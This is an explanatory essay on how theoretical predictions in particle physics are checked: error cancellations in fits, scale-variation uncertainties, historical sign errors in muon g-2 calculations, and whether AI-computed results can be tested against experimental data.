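Here L is the luminosity and ε is the fraction of events that the detector records and the analysis keeps. The parton distributions fᵢ and fⱼ describe how many partons of types i and j carry fractions x₁ and x₂ of their protons' momentum. The amplitude determines only σᵢⱼ, the cross-section for the two partons.

The outgoing quarks and gluons never reach the detector. They first radiate more quarks and gluons, and programs called parton showers approximate this radiation. All of these particles then form hadrons, at energies where the strong coupling is too large for an expansion in loops to work. Event generators simulate this step with models whose parameters physicists tune to data. Finally, the detector misses some hadrons and mismeasures others.

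Unfolding corrects a measurement for the detector's effects. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) had Claude and OpenAI's Codex unfold data from electron–positron collisions that the ALEPH experiment recorded in 1994. The agents measured thrust, which describes how closely an event resembles two back-to-back jets. They started from about 1.33 million real events and 752,000 simulated ones. The simulation shows how often the detector measures one value of thrust when the true value is another.

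Suppose two ranges of thrust contain 800 and 200 true events, and the detector puts 10% of each group in the wrong range. It records 740 and 260. Unfolding with the correct 10% recovers 800 and 200. If the simulation gives 5% instead, unfolding produces 767 and 233. The unfolded data would then agree with a faulty calculation that predicted 233 events in the second range and disagree with a correct one that predicted 200.

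In Badea and colleagues' study, physicists therefore inspected the agents' work at each stage. One plot showed an unexpected excess of events in one direction, which they traced to a particular region of the detector.

### Errors that hide each other

The parton distributions come from fits to data, so they can compensate for errors in the calculations used for the fits. Suppose a program calculates a cross-section for two colliding quarks that is 2% too large. If physicists use this result to fit the quark distributions to a measured rate, each distribution comes out about 1% too small. The errors cancel, and the predicted rate agrees with the data.

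The mistake would show up in electron-proton collisions, which involve only one parton distribution, because the prediction for them would now be 1% too low. Physicists therefore fit many processes together. But such a fit can also adjust several other quantities. *Simultaneous extraction of top quark mass, strong coupling, effective mixing angle* (2026) determines the three quantities in its title along with the parton distributions.

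Fitting the strong coupling αₛ to data can also hide errors in a calculation. To a first approximation, the number of three-jet events is αₛ multiplied by a calculated coefficient. If the coefficient is 4% too large, a fit makes αₛ 4% too small and matches the data equally well. Badea and colleagues quote a recent value from thrust of 0.1136 ± 0.0012, while the world average is 0.1180 ± 0.0009. The difference is almost 4%, or nearly three standard deviations if the two values are independent. It could come from the loop calculations, the treatment of hadron formation or the other measurements in the average. Physicists have set up a group to find out which assumptions cause such shifts. Its report, *A Task Force on Strong Coupling Determinations from Event Shapes* (2026), finds no broad consensus even on how to estimate the uncertainty of a theoretical prediction.

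### How large are the missing orders?

Every prediction leaves out the orders that nobody has computed. Physicists usually estimate their size by varying the reference scale μ, which a complete result can't depend on. They pick a central value, typically close to the energy of the process, then halve and double it and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty. For proton collisions, they also vary a second scale, which separates radiation included in the parton distributions from radiation included in the cross-section.

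Suppose nobody has computed the last term of 1 + a + a²(r + b ln(μ²/Q²)), the series used earlier to check a new order. With b = 1 and a coupling a of 0.1 at μ = Q, the prediction is 1.10. The coupling falls to 0.088 at μ = 2Q and rises to 0.116 at μ = Q/2, so the prediction ranges from 1.088 to 1.116. When somebody later computes r, the result at μ = Q increases by 0.01r. If r is 1, the new result is 1.11, within the range. If r is 5, it is 1.15, well outside. The range depends only on a and b, so it couldn't have shown that r was large.

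The factor of two is "merely a convention", according to *An extensive survey of the estimation of uncertainties from missing higher orders* (2014), and the range has no statistical meaning. Experimenters still often treat the range as the width of a bell curve when they fit data, as *Statistical Patterns of Theory Uncertainties* (2022) points out.

Sometimes the range is far too small. *NNLO QCD corrections to WWγ production at the LHC* (2026) gives the cross-section for producing two W bosons and a photon, in femtobarns (10⁻¹⁵ barns):

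| Order | Cross-section | Range from varying the scales |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest order | 2.98 | +3.7%, −4.5% |
| NLO | 6.10 | +4.9%, −3.9% |
| NNLO | 7.05 | +3.5%, −3.1% |
| Measured by ATLAS | 6.2 ± 0.8 ± 0.6 | |

The first correction doubled the result, although the expected change, based on the range, was about 4%. At the lowest order, this process doesn't involve the strong coupling, so varying the coupling's scale has no effect. Collisions between a quark and a gluon also contribute only from the next order onward. *Probabilistic definition of the perturbative theoretical uncertainty from missing higher orders* (2020) identifies such new channels as one reason the method fails.

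The method tends to work better once physicists have computed several orders. For Higgs boson production, the *Handbook of LHC Higgs Cross Sections* (2016) reports that the ranges were too narrow at lower orders, but that the range at the third correction lies entirely within the range at the second.

*Beyond Scale Variations* (Tackmann, 2024) proposes treating the missing coefficients as unknowns. In the toy series, a physicist would let r vary over a plausible range based on the known coefficients of similar series. Two predictions that contain the same r then shift together, which affects the uncertainty of their ratio. If two cross-sections each have a 10% uncertainty, their ratio has an uncertainty of 1% when the errors are 99.5% correlated, but 5% when they are 87.5% correlated. Varying μ doesn't show which correlation is right.

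The CMS experiment used this approach in its precise measurement of the W boson's mass. Lim and Poncelet tried a simple version on several LHC processes in *Robust estimates of theoretical uncertainties at fixed-order in perturbation theory* (2024). It reproduced the usual ranges where those worked well and did significantly better where they were typically too small. One drawback is that a fit to data can adjust r, which adds another way for a mistake in the calculation to go unnoticed.

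### A 2% mistake

Suppose a calculation predicts 100 ± 3 events and an experiment measures 104 ± 2. If the uncertainties are independent, the difference of 4 has an uncertainty of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6. The two values are therefore 4/3.6 = 1.1 standard deviations apart, which physicists would call good agreement.

A 2% mistake in the calculation would go unnoticed. If the correct prediction is 98, the measurement is 1.7 standard deviations away from it. If the correct prediction is 102, the gap is about 0.6. Neither gap is remarkable. A mistake can even improve the agreement, as it would if the correct prediction were 100 and the program gave 102. Better data would help only a little, because even a perfect measurement leaves the ±3 uncertainty on the prediction. If the ±3 comes from varying the scale, the 1.1 standard deviations are also only a rough guide.

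By contrast, comparing two exact formulas at a random point almost always reveals a 2% difference.

For the production of two W bosons and a photon, the NLO and NNLO predictions differ by 16%, yet both agree with the ATLAS measurement to within one standard deviation. Comparing a program's result with these data therefore couldn't show whether it had left out the entire NNLO correction.

### The muon's wrong sign

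Magnetic moments are among the most precisely measured quantities in physics, so one might expect them to be better at exposing mistakes. The muon's moment includes a small contribution from photons that scatter off each other by briefly turning into quarks. In the 1990s two groups calculated this light-by-light contribution as −7.9 ± 1.5 and −9.2 ± 3.2, in units of 10⁻¹⁰. The second group's paper, *Analysis of the Hadronic Light-by-Light Contributions to the Muon g-2*, said the calculation "establishes" a negative sign.

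In 2001 an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the muon's moment with an uncertainty of about 15 in the same units. The value was 2.6 standard deviations from the prediction, and many theorists wondered whether an unknown particle was responsible. Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, thought the existing calculations should be checked first. They recalculated the largest part of the light-by-light contribution and did much more of it analytically, leaving only a two-dimensional integral to evaluate numerically. Using the same model as one of the earlier groups, they got +5.6, whereas that group had got −5.6.

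In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita describe how they found their mistake. They repeated their own steps and got the same negative number. They then evaluated Knecht and Nyffeler's integral with their own numerical program and got the positive one, so the mistake had to be in the algebra that came before the integral. They had done that algebra with the program FORM, while Knecht and Nyffeler had used REDUCE. A product of two antisymmetric tensors that should equal −24 in spacetime came out as +24 in FORM, because FORM defines the tensor differently than they had assumed.

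The other group had made a different mistake with the same effect. Bijnens, Pallante and Prades report in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution* that their team had done the calculation twice, independently. Both versions had the correct sign on paper but ended up with the same wrong sign when the formula was entered into the integration program. The two versions agreed with each other and with earlier results, so the team "saw no reason to doubt" them.

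The corrected totals were +9.0 ± 1.5 and +8.3 ± 3.2. The second had changed by more than five times its stated uncertainty, which included doubts about the model of the quarks but not a possible sign error. The gap between theory and experiment shrank to 1.6 standard deviations.

The measurement gave theorists a reason to recheck the prediction, but the gap of 2.6 standard deviations could have come from chance, a new particle or a mistake in any of several contributions. The sign error had shifted the prediction by about 17 units, roughly as much as the uncertainty of the measurement. Theorists used the independent calculation to find the error and the contribution that contained it. Today's measurements have an uncertainty of only 1.45 units, so the same mistake would produce a gap of almost 12 standard deviations, counting only the measurement uncertainty. Physicists would still need a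 second calculation to show that a sign error, rather than a new particle, had caused the gap.

### The electron's five loops

Two five-loop calculations of the electron's magnetic moment once disagreed, and the disagreement was resolved without using the measured value. Wittig (2025), in *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments*, reports that the calculations now agree, giving 5.891 ± 0.061 and 5.870 ± 0.128 for the full five-loop coefficient.

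The two calculations were different enough for their agreement to be good evidence. One group had combined the diagrams into 389 pieces, while Sergey Volkov computed 3,213 pieces separately and removed the infinities in another way, so the corresponding pieces aren't supposed to match. For the first of the 389, the group got −0.161 and Volkov got +0.581. Aoyama and colleagues used lower-order results to calculate what each difference should be. For this piece they expected a difference of −0.7385 and found −0.7418 ± 0.0063. Volkov also repeated his calculation with a third way of removing infinities and got a consistent answer. Re-evaluating the 98 suspect pieces took about 32 million core hours.

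Experiment couldn't have settled the matter, even though physicists have measured the electron's moment to 0.11 parts per billion. The five-loop coefficient enters the prediction multiplied by (α/π)⁵, where α is the fine-structure constant. The following figures are in units of 10⁻¹²:

| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Four-loop contribution | −55.6 |
| Change in the prediction between two measured values of α | 1.4 |
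| Five-loop contribution | 0.40 |
| Uncertainty of the measured moment | 0.13 |
| Former disagreement between the five-loop results | 0.05 |

The disagreement was less than half of the measurement's uncertainty. A bigger obstacle is that the prediction depends on α, and the two best measurements of α, made with rubidium and caesium atoms, differ by 5.5 standard deviations. Switching between them changes the prediction by about 25 times the old disagreement and more than three times the five-loop contribution. Until physicists understand this difference, they can't use the measured moment to confirm the five-loop term. They can still use it to confirm the sign of the four-loop term, because reversing that sign would change the prediction by 111 units.

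Physicists can also calculate α from the electron's moment, without the two atomic measurements, by assuming the theory is correct. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) finds that nearly all the uncertainty in this value comes from measuring the moment and very little from the five-loop term. But a moment used to determine α can't also test the calculation, for the same reason that a rate used to fit parton distributions can't.

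### Which AI results could data test?

Programs that predict collider rates are the best candidates for experimental confirmation. *From nested soft-collinear subtraction to NNLO QCD predictions with large language models* (2026) describes how two groups of language-model agents, one guided by people and one largely autonomous, wrote such programs at NNLO. The programs cover deep inelastic scattering, in which an electron hits a quark inside a proton, and weak-boson fusion, in which two quarks each emit a W or Z boson and the bosons merge into a Higgs boson. The guided agents worked on a laptop, and a human expert submitted their larger jobs to a computing cluster. The autonomous agents had direct access to a cluster and investigated failed jobs themselves. After testing their program for weak-boson fusion, they extended it to events with an additional jet.

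The tests compared results with those from established programs written by people, including NNLOJET for scattering with one jet and proVBFH for weak-boson fusion. If a new program agrees with an established one to a fraction of a per cent, a measurement with a 10% uncertainty adds almost no evidence that the new one is correct.

Other AI results are much further from data:

| Result | What a measurement could test |
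|---|---|
| NNLO programs for two collider processes | Rates and distributions |
| Schwartz's C-parameter prediction | The shapes of electron–positron events |
| Claude's conversion factors for quark decays | Decay rates, but only in combination with simulations |
| Claude's nine-loop form factor | At most the part that it shares with Higgs decays in QCD |
| GPT-5.2 Pro's gluon formula | Only the ordinary limit, where the amplitude is zero |
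| Claude's nine-loop six-particle amplitude | Nothing |

Experiments can test the form factor and the gluon formula only through a limit or a shared part, and only weakly. The form factor is known to agree with Higgs decays only through the first few loops, and nobody can compute the QCD side at nine loops. Measuring zero for the gluon amplitude would confirm the textbook result but would not test the new formula.

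Event shapes are a more realistic target. Schwartz cites an analysis of heavy jet mass, a related measure, in which physicists applied the same kind of resummation to real data. They got an αₛ of 0.1145, with an uncertainty of about 0.002, whereas without resummation the value depended overwhelmingly on which part of the data they fitted. The C-parameter prediction still needs corrections for hadron formation before physicists can compare it with the old collider data, which are sparse near the shoulder. Schwartz mentions a follow-up project on this comparison.

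As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published comparison between experimental data and a new precision prediction that an AI system calculated in 2025 or 2026. The decay widths that Claude derived with the diagram forms agree with reference values for known particles, but they are textbook results. The FERMIACC agents compare simulated collisions with measurements, but standard programs do the calculations.

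AI has gone further in measurement. Besides the thrust measurement, *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) reports that agents reproduced published ALEPH and CMS results and made the first measurement of the Lund jet plane, a map of the radiation inside jets, in electron–positron collisions. Badea and colleagues plan to measure the C-parameter next and eventually want agents to work on both theory and experiment. If the same model did both, its prediction and its measurement could share a wrong assumption, so it would be safer to give one of the tasks to a different model or to people.

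### Is a calculation validated without data?

Badea and colleagues write that predictions made with AI "ultimately require experimental validation". This is true of claims about nature. But when physicists calculate what number a theory implies, the result can be correct even if the theory is false. The nine-loop amplitude, for example, is correct if it follows from planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills, although no particle obeys that theory.

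When a prediction agrees with data, the agreement supports the theory, the calculation, the parton distributions, the hadron model and the detector simulation all at once. It can't show that each of them is right, since two errors may cancel. When a prediction disagrees, at least one of them is wrong or the result is a statistical fluctuation. Physicists can attribute the disagreement to the theory only if they have already checked the calculation in some other way. In 2001 some physicists were looking for a new particle to explain a gap between prediction and measurement that came partly from a sign error in the calculation.

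Data can still expose mistakes that comparing programs would not. If every group leaves out the same important process, their programs will agree to many digits and still predict the wrong rate. Badea and colleagues prefer to test AI on electron–positron collisions, partly because the larger uncertainties in proton collisions can more easily hide an AI system's mistakes.
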